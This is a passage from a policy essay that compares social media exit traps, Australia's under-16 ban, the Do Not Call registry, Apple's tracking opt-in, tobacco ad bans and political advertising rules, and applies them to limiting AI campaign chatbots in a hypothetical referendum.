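The first and last rows together show how much worse off students are when they are left out. For the average user, using TikTok while others use it is worth $55 more than being the only student off it, but $24 less than having no TikTok on campus. Being the only student without TikTok is therefore $55 + $24 = $79 worse than having no TikTok on campus. For Instagram the figure is $53. Actual non-users of TikTok would have paid an average of $65 for everyone else to leave, which is reasonably close to the $79 implied by users' answers.

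Many users are therefore in the kind of trap that Bursztyn and colleagues described in theory. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users would have paid for everyone to leave, while the median Instagram user would have had to be paid about $10 to accept everyone leaving.

The middle row suggests that voluntary pacts may not hold. Even when fellow students have offers to leave, the average TikTok user would need to be paid $39 to leave. Many students would like the others to leave while they stay, perhaps because they enjoy being among the few who know the latest trends. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that helping people to coordinate may not be enough, since each would still have a reason to return. The students therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, as do two campaigns that both buy AI persuasion.

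The researchers had promised a large deactivation at any university where they recruited two thirds of the students, but they never reached that share, so no group ever left. They admit that this came close to deception. Participants in the Instagram experiment thought on average that the deactivation had a 45 percent chance of happening. The figures are therefore predictions of how it would feel to leave together. People can be wrong about that, as in the Facebook trial before the 2018 midterms, where many found leaving easier than they had expected.

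The participants were also self-selected. Only 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably valued the platforms more. Even so, 39 percent of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 percent of those who agreed.

### Fear of missing out is a different harm from persuasion

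When the researchers asked users why they stayed on a platform they wished didn't exist, the most common answer was fear of missing out, which 76 percent of these Instagram users and 40 percent of these TikTok users mentioned. One worried about being "completely out of the loop." Others mentioned entertainment, addiction or useful information. Persuasion was not among the main reasons. For comparison, the researchers also asked about map apps, which nobody needs to keep up with friends, and only 5 percent of respondents wanted a world without them.

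The results therefore show that a product can harm people who don't use it, but the $79 doesn't measure the harm of persuasion. Fear of missing out leads people to use the product, whereas a chatbot's effect on their neighbors' votes doesn't lead them to use the chatbot.

People also notice when friends leave them out, so they can put a price on it. They are much worse at noticing persuasion, as the experiments on false claims and hidden promotions showed. Researchers could ask the water town's residents what they would pay to keep campaign chatbots out of town for the four weeks before the vote. The answers would measure how much residents worry about AI persuasion, which may be far more or far less than the harm it does them would justify.

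A trap could still develop if organizations made life harder for people who avoid chatbots. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) point out in a policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, that people without accounts can't see comments on TikTok or full threads on X. They suggest that regulators look closely at features whose main purpose is to disadvantage non-users. If the town council answered questions about the water sale only through a chatbot, residents would feel a similar pressure to use it, which the council could remove by also printing the answers in a leaflet.

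The brief is more cautious about stronger measures. A tax on use would help people who stay away but hurt those who remain, because their friends would leave. Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that a broad ban for adults makes sense, since many users benefit from the platforms and older adults may fear missing out less than students do. Some of them disclose a financial interest in another remedy through Nomo, a company they founded that works with retailers and other firms to encourage people to take breaks from social media together.

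### Trials that assign whole school years or schools

Two British trials test real changes in behavior instead of asking people to imagine leaving together. In Bradford, the IRL ("in real life") trial will assign whole school year groups to cut back on social media. According to its entry in the public ISRCTN trial registry, *The IRL Trial* (2026), the researchers aim to recruit 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15 in 30 to 36 year groups. In half of the groups, an app will limit social media to one hour a day and block it from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. for six weeks. The other pupils will install the same app without the limits.

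The study's main outcome measure is anxiety. Enrollment was due to run from September 2026 to March 2027, and the researchers hope to finish their analysis by mid-2027, according to the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*.

This design can detect effects that a trial of scattered individuals misses. In the earlier example of a platform that influences opinion on the water sale, a resident's support changed by 2 points if only that resident left and by 5 if everyone did. A year-group trial could capture any part of the other 3 points that comes from classmates.

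It would still miss influence from parents, siblings and friends in other years. Year groups with and without limits will also attend the same schools. If pupils without limits spend less time online because their friends in another year do, the difference between the groups will shrink. The limits exclude WhatsApp and other messaging apps because families rely on them. This exclusion is sensible for a study of anxiety, but it leaves teenagers one of the main routes by which they could pass arguments to each other.

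Assigning groups also makes the results less precise than 4,500 pupils would suggest, because pupils in the same year share teachers, friends and quarrels. The usual adjustment divides the number of pupils by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the size of each group and r measures how alike its members are. With 36 groups of 125 pupils and an invented r of 0.02, the divisor is about 3.5, so the trial would be about as informative as one with 1,300 unrelated pupils. A small effect could go undetected.

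The second trial assigns each school as a whole to one group, so no school contains pupils from both. ISRCTN's *NOMO app and teenage social media use* (2025) describes a plan to recruit 14,000 pupils in England and Wales. Staff at half of the schools would encourage pupils to use NOMO, an app that offers shared challenges and rewards for spending less time on social media. The other schools would get the app after the trial, which was due to end in February 2026. The registry entry contains no results.

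Pupils could ignore the app, so the trial tests the effect of inviting them to cut back together, not the effect of everyone doing so. Its main measure is pupils' own estimate of how long they spent on social media on their last full school day. If teachers have spent three months praising the app, some pupils may report less time than they spent.

Neither trial measures political opinions, so we will learn little about persuasion from them, but a similar design could be used to study it. Researchers could give a persuasive chatbot to no volunteers in some towns, half the volunteers in others and all of them in the rest. They could then compare the volunteers without a chatbot in the second group of towns with the volunteers in the first group. Any difference in their opinions would have come through other people. This would test whether opting out protects someone whose neighbors keep using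 the chatbot.

### Australia's ban for under-16s

Australia has tried to make a much larger group leave social media. Since December 10, 2025, ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalties. Companies removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the early months, according to Social Media Today.

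Surveys of children make the ban look less effective than that number does. *Early days, early insights* (2026), from the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, compares the answers 803 children aged 10 to 15 gave shortly before the ban and about three months after it began.

| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
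| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Thought most children their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Thought children without social media were missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Used messaging apps at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |

The share of children with an account fell by about a fifth, but the share using the platforms hardly changed, partly because children can watch videos without an account or borrow someone else's. Most children reported little or no change in their well-being or offline activities, and 65 percent thought the ban had not affected them.

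The fear of missing out eased somewhat, although most children were still on the platforms. The share of parents who felt they had to conform to what other parents allowed also fell, from 22.6 to 17.3 percent. A law may therefore change people's expectations of each other before it changes much of their behavior, which an individual who quits can't do.

Children also sent messages more often, so a ban on public platforms may move some conversations into private messages. There was no significant change in how often they used AI chatbots. Because so few children left social media, these results don't show what would happen if most of them did.

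The survey had no comparison group, so some of the changes could have other causes, such as the children growing a few months older or the many news stories about the harms of social media. A smaller University of Newcastle study, which followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17, provides a rough comparison. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that daily use declined slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose among those over 16, whom the ban doesn't cover. The ban may have prevented a rise among the younger group. Even so, more than 85 percent of the under-16s in the study still used restricted platforms.

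Researchers explain the weak results differently. The eSafety Commissioner blames the companies' age checks. Half of the children who still had an account said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18 percent said that a platform had wrongly estimated it. Most didn't need a VPN, software that can hide which country a user is in, and only 7 percent had used one.

Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bans Fail*, emphasize the influence of friends more. They surveyed 746 Australian teenagers four months after the ban began and found that only about one in four 14- and 15-year-olds complied. Teenagers said they would stop only after about two thirds of their peers had. They also saw those who complied as less popular, so the most influential teenagers tended to stay. ECONtribute's policy brief on the same research, also titled *Why Bans Fail* (2026), adds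 that those who complied were more bored and found it harder to keep up with friends.

Suppose each of 100 banned teenagers will stay off the platforms only if at least 67 of them do. If companies remove 25 or 50, those teenagers have a reason to find a way back. If companies remove 70, the other 30 have a reason to leave as well, and the ban starts to sustain itself. In this model, a half-enforced ban achieves almost nothing. Real teenagers have different thresholds, and they may not do what they say in a survey. But the example shows why results after three or four months can't settle whether a well-enforced ban would work.

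The two explanations fit together. Where companies don't remove accounts, the decision to leave falls to teenagers, who then look to their friends.

A limit on AI persuasion probably wouldn't have such a tipping point. People mostly talk to chatbots alone, and a resident who asks one about water bills gets much the same answer however many of her friends use it. In the million-voter example, each person who opted out lowered the expected yes vote by a fifth of a vote, whether she was the first or the last. A rule that removed half the exposure would therefore remove about half the direct effect on votes, even if nobody's friends changed their habits.

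The problem with age checks is more relevant to AI. Australia's law puts the duty on companies so that families don't have to act alone, but three months later many children still had their accounts because nobody had asked their age. A ban on covert campaign chatbots could fail in the same way, and the failure would be harder to see because voters may not know that the friendly stranger texting them about the water company is a machine.

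## What the regulation of commercial advertising shows

Governments restricted advertising long before chatbots existed. Their rules include opt-outs, such as the US list of phone numbers that telemarketers must not call, and collective remedies, such as bans on cigarette commercials.

The two kinds of rule deal with different harms. A sales call at dinnertime mainly bothers the person who picks up the phone, so a working opt-out removes most of the harm. A cigarette commercial may lead someone to smoke, and the smoker's family then breathes the smoke even if they never saw the commercial. The voter in the water town wants protection from both kinds of harm. She wants the campaign to stop texting her, and she doesn't want to be harmed by what it persuades other people to do.

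### Do Not Call

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened the National Do Not Call Registry on June 27, 2003. People registered more than 10 million numbers in the first four days, and by September 2025 the list had 258.5 million, according to the FTC's *Biennial Report to Congress* (2025). Telemarketers have to remove newly registered numbers from their call lists at least every 31 days.

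Most people who registered said they got fewer calls. A Harris Poll described in BetaNews' *3 out of 4 Registered for Do-Not-Call* (2006) found that 76 percent of US adults had signed up. Of those, 61 percent said they got far fewer calls and 18 percent said they got none. In another survey, which the FTC publicized, registered people got an average of 6 calls a month, compared with 22 for unregistered people.

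Respondents to that survey also reported an 80 percent drop in calls after they registered. In its 2005 report *Telemarketing*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, called a survey result that large questionable. The FTC didn't know how many calls people had received before the registry opened, so it couldn't check their answers.

Comparing registered with unregistered people can also overstate the benefit of registering, because callers who lose some numbers may dial the others more often. Suppose 1,000 households each get 20 sales calls a month. Half of them register, and their calls fall to 5. If telemarketers redirect a third of the 7,500 calls they can no longer make, the other 500 households get 25 calls each. A survey would show a gap of 20 calls, but registering cut each household's calls by only 15, and the other 5 are extra calls to households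 that didn't register.

Khim-Yong Goh, Kai-Lung Hui and Ivan Png found signs of such a shift, according to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST 2017). Telemarketers had to stop calling the first wave of registered numbers on October 1, 2003. After that date, markets where the first wave had been 1 percent larger had 3.1 percent more new registrations.

According to the researchers, the people least interested in sales offers registered first. Those who remained were better prospects, so telemarketers called them more, and the extra calls drove some of them to register too. The researchers inferred the extra calls from the registrations instead of counting them, but they concluded that neither personal preferences nor people copying their neighbors explained the pattern.

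Hui (2014) argues in *Should we set up do not call for person-to-person calls?* that a registry can help marketers by screening out people who would never have bought anything. Telemarketing companies had fought hard against the do-not-call list, but two years later ABC News ran a report titled *Do-Not-Call List a Success ... Even for Telemarketers* (Kongshaug, 2005).

A political campaign could gain in the same way. In the million-voter example, each person who opted out lowered the expected yes vote by a fifth of a vote, but only because nobody took her place. If the campaign can pay for 400,000 conversations and replaces everyone who leaves with someone just as persuadable, opting out doesn't lower the expected yes vote until fewer than 400,000 voters remain. If the people who leave were the hardest to persuade, the yes vote could rise.

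The registry has done much less to stop callers who ignore the law. Internet telephony lets them place huge numbers of calls cheaply from anywhere in the world, and they can fake the number that appears on the recipient's screen. Monthly complaints about illegal robocalls, which play a recorded message, rose from about 63,000 in late 2009 to more than 375,000 in fiscal year 2017, fell to about 92,000 by 2024, and rose to about 133,000 in 2025. Complaints are an imperfect measure of calls, since people may give up complaining.

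The FTC attributes part of the decline since 2017 to its enforcement, including action against the internet telephone companies that carry the calls. All the major telephone companies now offer call blocking or filtering. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates them, has cut more than 1,300 noncompliant providers off from the US network. People who opt out therefore still depend on regulators and telephone companies to limit illegal calls through measures that no individual could take.

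Changing the legal default didn't stop unwanted calls either. A company needs a person's written permission before making most sales robocalls, even if the number isn't on the list. Yet robocalls accounted for 1.6 million of the 2.6 million complaints in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the FTC's *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025).

The registry would do little for the voter even if every caller obeyed it. It covers only sales calls, so the buyer's campaign can phone her about the referendum even though she is on the list. It also exempts callers who raise money for political purposes, ask for charitable donations or conduct surveys, and a company can call its own customers for 18 months after a purchase unless they ask it to stop.

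### How much the default matters

Opt-outs also depend on people making the effort. *An Empirical Analysis of Data Deletion* explains that the US CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 requires companies to include a clear way to unsubscribe in commercial email. Unlike the telephone registry, the Act makes people opt out of one sender at a time, and a sender who is already breaking the law can ignore the request.

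Refusing targeted advertising used to take even more effort. In 2010 the US advertising industry introduced AdChoices, a program that let people opt out of ads based on their browsing. They had to notice a small icon on an advertisement, click it and make their choice on a separate website. People say in surveys that they care a lot about privacy, but *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* found that only 0.23 percent of US ad impressions came from users who had opted out. (An impression is one showing of one ad.)

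Apple's iPhone provides the clearest test of the default. Until April 2021, apps could track a user's activity across other companies' apps unless the user found the setting to turn it off. Since then, each app has had to ask permission first, in a standard pop-up. *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* (Kraft, Skiera and Koschella, 2023) measured the change with data on billions of ad impressions in 19 countries.

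| Arrangement in the United States | What happens if the user does nothing | Impressions that advertisers couldn't track |
|---|---|---|
| AdChoices | Tracking | 0.23% (opted out) |
| Apple before April 2021 | Tracking | 27% |
| Apple since April 2021 | No tracking | 82% |

The AdChoices figure comes from a different set of ads, and the 27 percent includes children, whom Apple never let apps track. Even so, Apple's rule change tripled the share of impressions that advertisers couldn't track.

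The new figure doesn't mean that 82 percent of people refused. An app can track someone only if the user is an adult who hasn't blocked all such requests, the app asks, and the user agrees. If apps asked for permission on only 40 percent of their traffic and half of those users agreed, 20 percent would be trackable. The assumption that half would agree is consistent with later figures from AppsFlyer, a company that measures advertising, which show that about half of users in France and Germany opted in, according to IT Brief UK. Many people apparently have no strong preference, so whether they are tracked depends on the default.

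A default could decide the water referendum too. Suppose chatbots had a setting that blocked political persuasion, and the town's 6,000 users ended up with it on at the rates in the table. If the chatbots persuade one in twenty of the remaining users to switch from no to yes, then starting from 4,900 yes votes out of 10,000:

- With 0.23 percent protected (14 people), 299 switch and the sale passes with 5,199 votes.
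- With 27 percent protected (1,620 people), 219 switch and it passes with 5,119.
- With 82 percent protected (4,920 people), 54 switch and it fails with 4,954.

All three arrangements let each user choose. Only the last one helps the voter, who doesn't use a chatbot and had no say in it.

Apple's rule also worked because Apple enforced it in software, by withholding the identifier that advertisers used to recognize a phone. The CAN-SPAM Act and the robocall rules depend on senders obeying them or on officials catching those who don't.

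Even so, Apple's rule still lets a company track people across its own apps. Kraft and colleagues also cite a study of 1,759 British apps, many of which could still collect enough information to recognize a device by other means. The rule didn't remove the ads, either. Because personalization adds little to a chatbot's persuasiveness, a similar prompt about personal data would probably do little against AI persuasion. A more useful prompt would ask users whether a chatbot may argue for a sponsor.

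Kraft and colleagues, one of whom runs an advertising technology company, estimate that the rule also cost app publishers 21 percent of their US advertising revenue from Apple users. Trackable impressions sold for 51 percent more than untrackable ones, and the rule made fewer impressions trackable. If an untrackable impression sells for $1, the average price falls from $1.37 to $1.09. The researchers point out that lower profits could reduce the variety and quality of content people get, including people who never thought about tracking.

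The design of a consent prompt can affect how people respond. In a small experiment that Kraft and colleagues cite, 77 percent of people accepted tracking by websites when the banner had no button for refusing at once, compared with 55 percent across all designs. Germany's competition authority found that Apple had given its own apps more favorable prompts than other companies' apps. Apple has agreed to make the prompts for other companies' apps neutral in wording and appearance, according to Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* (August 2026). A chatbot company that sells advertising would have a similar interest in how it asked users about sponsored persuasion.

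### Cigarette advertising bans

Opting out of advertising through a setting or registry does not protect people from what others do after seeing it, so governments that wanted less smoking restricted the advertising itself. The United States banned cigarette commercials from television and radio in 1971. Norway banned all tobacco advertising in 1975, and Finland did the same in 1977.

Economists have long suspected that banning advertising in one or two media achieves little, because companies move their money to the others. *The Effect of Advertising on Tobacco and Alcohol Consumption* adds that companies may also spend more in total to make up for lost sales. The size of the loss depends on diminishing returns, meaning each additional advertisement in a medium brings in fewer sales than the last.

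As an invented example, suppose a cigarette company spends $100 million a year and divides it equally among the media open to it. In each medium, the extra sales equal the square root of the spending there. With n media and a budget of B, the total effect is

n × √(B / n) = √(n × B)

| Media still open | Spending in each | Total effect on sales | Share of the original effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10 million | 31.6 | 100% |
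| 9 | $11.1 million | 30.0 | 95% |
| 5 | $20 million | 22.4 | 71% |
| 1 | $100 million | 10.0 | 32% |
| 0 | None | 0 | 0% |

If a company advertises in ten media, banning advertising in the first removes 5 percent of the original effect, and banning it in the last removes 32 percent. A government that bans advertising in nine of the ten therefore leaves the company with almost a third of that effect.

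In *Tobacco Advertising*, Saffer and Chaloupka (1999) looked for this pattern in data on 22 wealthy countries from 1970 to 1992. They sorted each country's rules into weak, limited and comprehensive bans, and accounted for prices and incomes. Limited bans had little or no effect, while comprehensive bans reduced tobacco consumption by 6.3 percent. In the version they published in 2000, the reduction was 5.4 percent for tobacco and 7.4 percent for cigarettes.

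They also predicted that removing tobacco billboards, which US companies had agreed to do in a legal settlement with the states, would have little effect on total advertising or smoking. According to the Interagency Committee on Smoking and Health, Chaloupka later found that the companies moved the money into promotion in shops.

Other estimates show a similar pattern. In a review for its model, *Optimizing Tobacco Advertising Bans in Seven Latin American Countries* estimated that a partial ban reduces the share of people who smoke by 1 percent and a comprehensive ban reduces it by 9 percent.

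The evidence is less solid than this agreement suggests. *Advertising bans as a means of tobacco control policy* (Quentin, Neubauer and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 24 studies that tracked national consumption over time. Eighteen found lower consumption after a ban, but the difference was statistically significant in only ten. Ten is still many more than expected by chance, because if bans did nothing, fewer than one of the 24 should find a significant fall. But 15 of the studies examined the same American ban with overlapping data, so their results aren't independent.

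Most of these studies marked the years without a ban as 0 and the years with one as 1, so anything else that changed at about the same time looks like an effect of the ban. Finland's consumption was an estimated 7 percent lower than it would have been without its ban, but the government had introduced other tobacco rules alongside it. Quentin and colleagues also note that Saffer and Chaloupka found the larger effect of comprehensive bans only when they limited the analysis to 1984 through 1992. Saffer and Chaloupka said this was because too few countries had comprehensive bans before then.

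The strongest challenge comes from Nelson's *Cigarette Demand, Structural Change, and Advertising Bans*, which found no effect from any kind of ban in data from 20 wealthy countries between 1970 and 1995. One of his objections is that an existing decline in smoking can be mistaken for the effect of a ban. Suppose smoking falls by 3 percent a year for 20 years, and the government bans advertising halfway through. Average consumption will be much lower in the second decade than in the first even if the ban did nothing. Nelson therefore compared yearly rates of change, which in this example are the same before and after the ban.

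He also argued that the decline in smoking may have helped bring about the bans. As fewer people smoked, the political climate turned against tobacco companies and bans became easier to pass. A country with a ban would then have less smoking partly because smoking was already lower there before the ban.

Alcohol seems to work the opposite way. *Alcohol Consumption and Alcohol Advertising Bans* (Saffer and Dave, 2002) found that heavier drinking makes governments more likely to ban alcohol advertising. This would make bans look less effective than they are. After allowing for this, the paper estimated that one additional ban could cut consumption by 5 to 8 percent, which is also hard to reconcile with the claim that partial bans achieve nothing.

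Nelson's method is poor at detecting slow effects. If a ban works mainly by discouraging teenagers from starting, a 6 percent reduction might take 15 years to appear. That would change the yearly rate by only 0.4 percentage points, which changes in prices and incomes could easily mask.

Newer studies of individuals support the idea that bans affect who starts smoking. In a combined analysis of 16 studies with about half a million participants, reported by the BMJ Group in 2025, bans were associated with a 37 percent lower risk of taking up smoking and 20 percent lower odds of being a smoker. (If 25 percent of people smoke, lowering the odds by 20 percent would reduce that to about 21 percent.) The researchers found no link between bans and quitting. Most of the studies were observational, so the bans may not have caused the whole difference. Most also looked at partial bans, which again suggests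 that partial bans may have some effect.

| Analysis | Partial bans | Comprehensive bans |
|---|---|---|
| Saffer and Chaloupka | Little or no effect on consumption | Consumption down 6.3% |
| *Optimizing Tobacco Advertising Bans in Seven Latin American Countries* | Share who smoke down 1% | Share who smoke down 9% |
| Nelson | No effect on consumption | No effect on consumption |

I think a comprehensive ban probably lowers smoking by several percent, and by more than a partial ban does, because the theory is plausible and most of the estimates support it. Nelson's objections are too serious for the 6 percent figure to count as a measured fact.

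An advertising ban can also reduce smoking without making cigarettes less appealing. Tremblay and Tremblay, in *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking*, argue that companies that can't advertise compete less, so prices rise and people smoke less. Studies that treat price as a separate influence would miss this part of the ban's effect. A ban on campaign chatbots wouldn't work this way, because votes don't have a price.

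### The anti-smoking messages that disappeared

US broadcasters could air cigarette commercials until the 1971 ban, but from 1967 they also had to air anti-smoking messages free of charge. The Federal Communications Commission ruled that year that its Fairness Doctrine, which required stations to cover both sides of controversial issues, applied to cigarette advertising. Stations had to air roughly one anti-smoking message for every four or five cigarette commercials.

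The broadcast ban ended stations' obligation to air anti-smoking messages along with the cigarette commercials, so its effect on smoking depended on how strong each kind of message was. Suppose a station airs 100 cigarette commercials and 20 anti-smoking messages. If each commercial adds 1 unit to smoking and each anti-smoking message removes 6, the commercials add 100 and the messages remove 120, so smoking rises by 20 when both disappear. If each message removes only 4 units, smoking falls by 20. With one anti-smoking message for every five commercials, the ban increases smoking only if each message is more than five times as strong as a commercial.

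Some evidence suggests that the anti-smoking messages worked. Among the studies that Quentin and colleagues reviewed, Franke's found that the messages reduced consumption while cigarette advertising didn't increase it. Schneider and colleagues estimated that the ban raised consumption by 4.9 percent, though that could be due to chance. Other studies found that the ban lowered consumption, and one estimated that it did so by 3 to 4 percent in 1992.

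The ban didn't end the industry's advertising either. According to the studies in the review, total spending fell at first, but spending on print advertising rose sharply. They also found that advertising spending rose by 200 percent between 1970 and 1980. US consumer prices roughly doubled over that decade, so the real increase was probably smaller.

Governments and companies can pay for counter-advertising without a broadcasting rule. Under their settlement with the states, tobacco companies were to contribute $1.5 billion over five years to public education, which Saffer and Chaloupka estimated could cut tobacco use by about 2 percent. That is a third of the reduction they estimated for a comprehensive advertising ban, but public education doesn't stop anyone from advertising.

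The Fairness Doctrine worked by getting the reply to the same audience as the original message. If the water company's buyer talks to 2,000 residents through a private chatbot, opponents who send out a leaflet will miss some of them and can't answer claims they never saw. A closer equivalent would require the chatbot to give the other side's main arguments in the same conversation. But health groups made many of the replies under the Fairness Doctrine, whereas here the chatbot would write the reply. A company that wanted the sale to pass could make that reply weak.

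### Junk food

The United Kingdom has had its own partial ban since January 2026. Companies can't advertise certain less healthy foods on television before 9 p.m. or in paid online ads at any hour. The rules don't cover posters. Companies can also still advertise a brand as long as no such product appears, so a burger chain can show its name and a cheerful family. If a law stopped chatbots from mentioning a referendum, the buyer of the water company could likewise have them praise its own record in other towns.

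London's transport authority banned junk food advertising from its network in 2019. To tell whether the ban changed what Londoners ate, researchers need to estimate what households would have bought without it, for example from purchases in a region with no ban. The estimate would be wrong if London's habits were changing for other reasons. It would still provide a better comparison than most of the tobacco studies had, because they followed a single country where the ban applied everywhere.

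Chile went further with a 2016 law that put black warning labels on packages, restricted marketing to children and removed the products from schools. A daytime ban on broadcast advertising followed in 2018. Because the law's measures arrived together, a later change in what Chileans bought can't show the effect of the advertising restrictions alone.

Companies could also respond to a ban by cutting prices, if that is the best way left to win customers from their rivals. Cheaper potato chips would then undo part of the health benefit. Tremblay and Tremblay expect a ban to raise cigarette prices, so a ban's effect on prices may depend on the market.

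### Advertising that people can't avoid

A person can turn off a television but can avoid a billboard on the way to work only by taking another route. In 2007 São Paulo banned almost all outdoor advertising to improve how its streets looked, and thousands of billboards came down. The city later allowed advertising again on bus shelters and public clocks. The ban shows that a very large city can remove most advertising from public space, but it doesn't show whether residents bought different things as a result.

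US law has a related concept, the captive audience, for people who can't reasonably avoid a message. Courts let governments do more to protect them, especially at home. *Marketing Privacy* (2003), a law article, describes telemarketing calls as a substantial invasion of residential privacy and cites the Supreme Court's decision in *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970). That case upheld a law that let householders order a company to stop mailing them advertisements they considered sexually provocative. Because householders made that judgment, officials didn't have to decide which mail was acceptable.

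The Court expects people to put up with more in public. A year later, in *Cohen v. California*, it overturned the conviction of a man who had worn a jacket with a vulgar anti-draft slogan in a courthouse, reasoning in part that anyone offended by the words could look away.

Unwanted text messages from a campaign chatbot resemble the mail in *Rowan*, and a right to make them stop would fit that decision well. Such a right is harder to apply to AI-written posts and comments, because a resident who wants to look away from them has to read them first to identify them, and even then she may not be able to tell. People are not a captive audience for their relatives either, although a relative may be harder to avoid than a billboard.

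### How far the comparison holds

The opt-outs that worked applied to something people could recognize. A telemarketer who wants a sale eventually has to name a product, and someone who gets an illegal call can report it. The FTC publishes the phone numbers from those complaints every day so that telephone companies can block them. Regulators might never receive complaints about AI persuasion, because most people in the bookshop and AI Watchdog experiments didn't notice or report it. They would have to rely on audits instead.

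To encourage tools for one version of this problem, the FTC announced a contest in 2023 for ways to detect AI-cloned voices, and four entries won the following year. But detecting a synthetic voice doesn't reveal whether the person behind it wants something from the listener. Even when people know a chatbot is a machine, it may have a hidden sponsor.

Advertising bans also had a clear measure of success. Governments know how many cigarettes people buy, and most people agree that less smoking is better. Even with decades of sales figures, economists still dispute whether the bans worked. A town votes on the sale of its water company once, and nobody can observe how it would have voted without the chatbots. A 6 percent drop in yes votes wouldn't be a success in itself either, because some residents think the sale is a good idea. A regulator would have to target something that doesn't depend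 on which side is right, such as false claims, hidden sponsors or the number of conversations a campaign pays for.

Campaigns would probably find substitutes at least as easily as cigarette companies did. A campaign that can't use a chatbot to text voters could have the same model write posts, comments and scripts for volunteers. This is less worrying in one respect than the shift from television to print, because long conversations persuade people much more than brief messages do, so a rule that pushed campaigns from conversations to brief messages would remove much of the effect per person. But a few posts may reach far more people, so the rule would help only if exposure rose proportionally less than the effect per person fell.

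Collective rules should be easier to enforce for chatbots because a small number of companies run the most popular ones, and each could change a default for all its users in a day, as Apple did. Who checked the result would matter, since a chatbot company might be selling the persuasion itself, whereas Apple had no stake in other companies' tracking. Rules for these companies would also miss anyone running an open model on a laptop, who is in much the same position as an overseas robocaller. The registry's record suggests that such people would be a lasting problem, but that the rules could still be worth having for everyone else.

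No advertising law stops a viewer from repeating a commercial to a relative. But if a limit on campaign chatbots keeps a voter's brother-in-law from talking to one, he can't repeat a figure from that conversation to her at dinner. Registering her own phone number to opt out doesn't give her this protection.

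## Rules for political advertising and AI persuasion

Governments usually regulate political advertising separately from other advertising, and their rules for it differ more than their rules for cigarette advertising. A television commercial advocating the sale of a public water company would be illegal in the United Kingdom, while a law banning that commercial in the United States would almost certainly be unconstitutional.

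### The British ban on political commercials

Parliament banned paid political commercials when commercial television began in 1954, and the Communications Act 2003 bans them on television and radio. According to Lewis (2014), in *Animal Defenders International v UK*, the Act defines "political" broadly, to include attempts to influence an election, a referendum, a government decision or public opinion on a controversial matter. Neither the water company's buyer nor the residents who oppose the sale could buy airtime to campaign on it. The largest parties get free broadcasts instead.

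The ban helps even people who own no television, because it limits what their neighbors see. It is meant to stop rich groups from dominating public debate. Officials have to decide whether a commercial is political, but not whether it is true or manipulative. They judged a commercial by the antipoverty campaign Make Poverty History to be political and kept it off the air.

Animal Defenders International, a campaign group, challenged the ban after failing to get clearance for a commercial showing a girl and a chimpanzee in a cage. The European Court of Human Rights had already ruled against similar bans in Switzerland in 2001 and Norway in 2008, but in 2013 it upheld the British ban by nine votes to eight (Ó Fathaigh, 2013, *Case law Strasbourg Animal Defenders v UK*).

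The majority gave weight to how carefully Parliament and the British courts had examined the ban. It accepted that judging commercials one by one would lead to lawsuits, and that rich groups might hide behind small charities. The group could still use newspapers, leaflets and the internet, which the majority considered less immediate and powerful than broadcasting.

The dissenting judges replied that a state shouldn't ban speech if a milder rule would be enough, and that most other European countries manage with milder rules. They asked why an almost identical ban was unnecessary in Switzerland but necessary in Britain. They also objected that the quality of a parliamentary debate can't determine whether a law violates somebody's rights. Lewis shares much of this criticism.

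If a medium's power justifies limits on paid political messages, as the majority reasoned, the case for limiting campaign chatbots is strong, because a conversation with one shifted opinion more than a commercial did in experiments with paid participants. But the majority also relied on the internet as an alternative for groups that couldn't advertise on television, so a ban covering both television and the internet would be much harder to defend. The current ban doesn't stop anyone from using a chatbot to text voters.

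### Europe's transparency law and the companies that left

The European Union chose to make political advertising more transparent instead of banning it. Its Regulation on the Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising has applied since October 10, 2025. It requires disclosure and record-keeping and limits how advertisers target people, according to Open Terms Archive's *Political Advertising After the TTPA*. Because the regulation covers paid messages designed to influence a referendum, a campaign that paid for a chatbot would probably have to disclose the payment.

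Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling political advertising in the EU, and Meta followed in July 2025 (Euronews, 2025). Meta objected to a requirement to get each user's separate, explicit consent before using their data for political targeting, according to Search Engine Land. The two companies dominate online advertising in Europe, so their withdrawal made the EU's transparency law work like a partial ban on online political ads.

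Hungary held one of the first national elections after they left. Liberties' *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026) describes how political advertising continued in disguise:

- A group linked to a pro-government network placed 183 advertisements on Meta's platforms and spent about €200,000. Meta later classified 84 percent of them as political, but many had already reached a large audience, and the group resubmitted removed ads with small changes.
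- A profile created in late March under a false name, with a Russian businessman's photograph, placed at least 34 advertisements within days. Liberties says at least 6.8 million users saw them. Hungary has fewer than 10 million people, so that figure may count some people more than once.
- Pages posing as opposition supporters used AI-generated videos to promote two small parties against the main challenger. Both parties denied any connection.

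Hungary had no working authority to enforce the regulation during the campaign. Liberties concludes that the withdrawal moved political influence into less visible forms without reducing attempts to influence voters. The first claim is well supported, but the second is not, because the brief relies on press investigations and does not measure total activity before and after the withdrawal. Tech Policy Press' *EU political ad rules leave elections open to foreign manipulation* reports that researchers also found election advertisements in Cyprus still on sale on platforms that had banned them.

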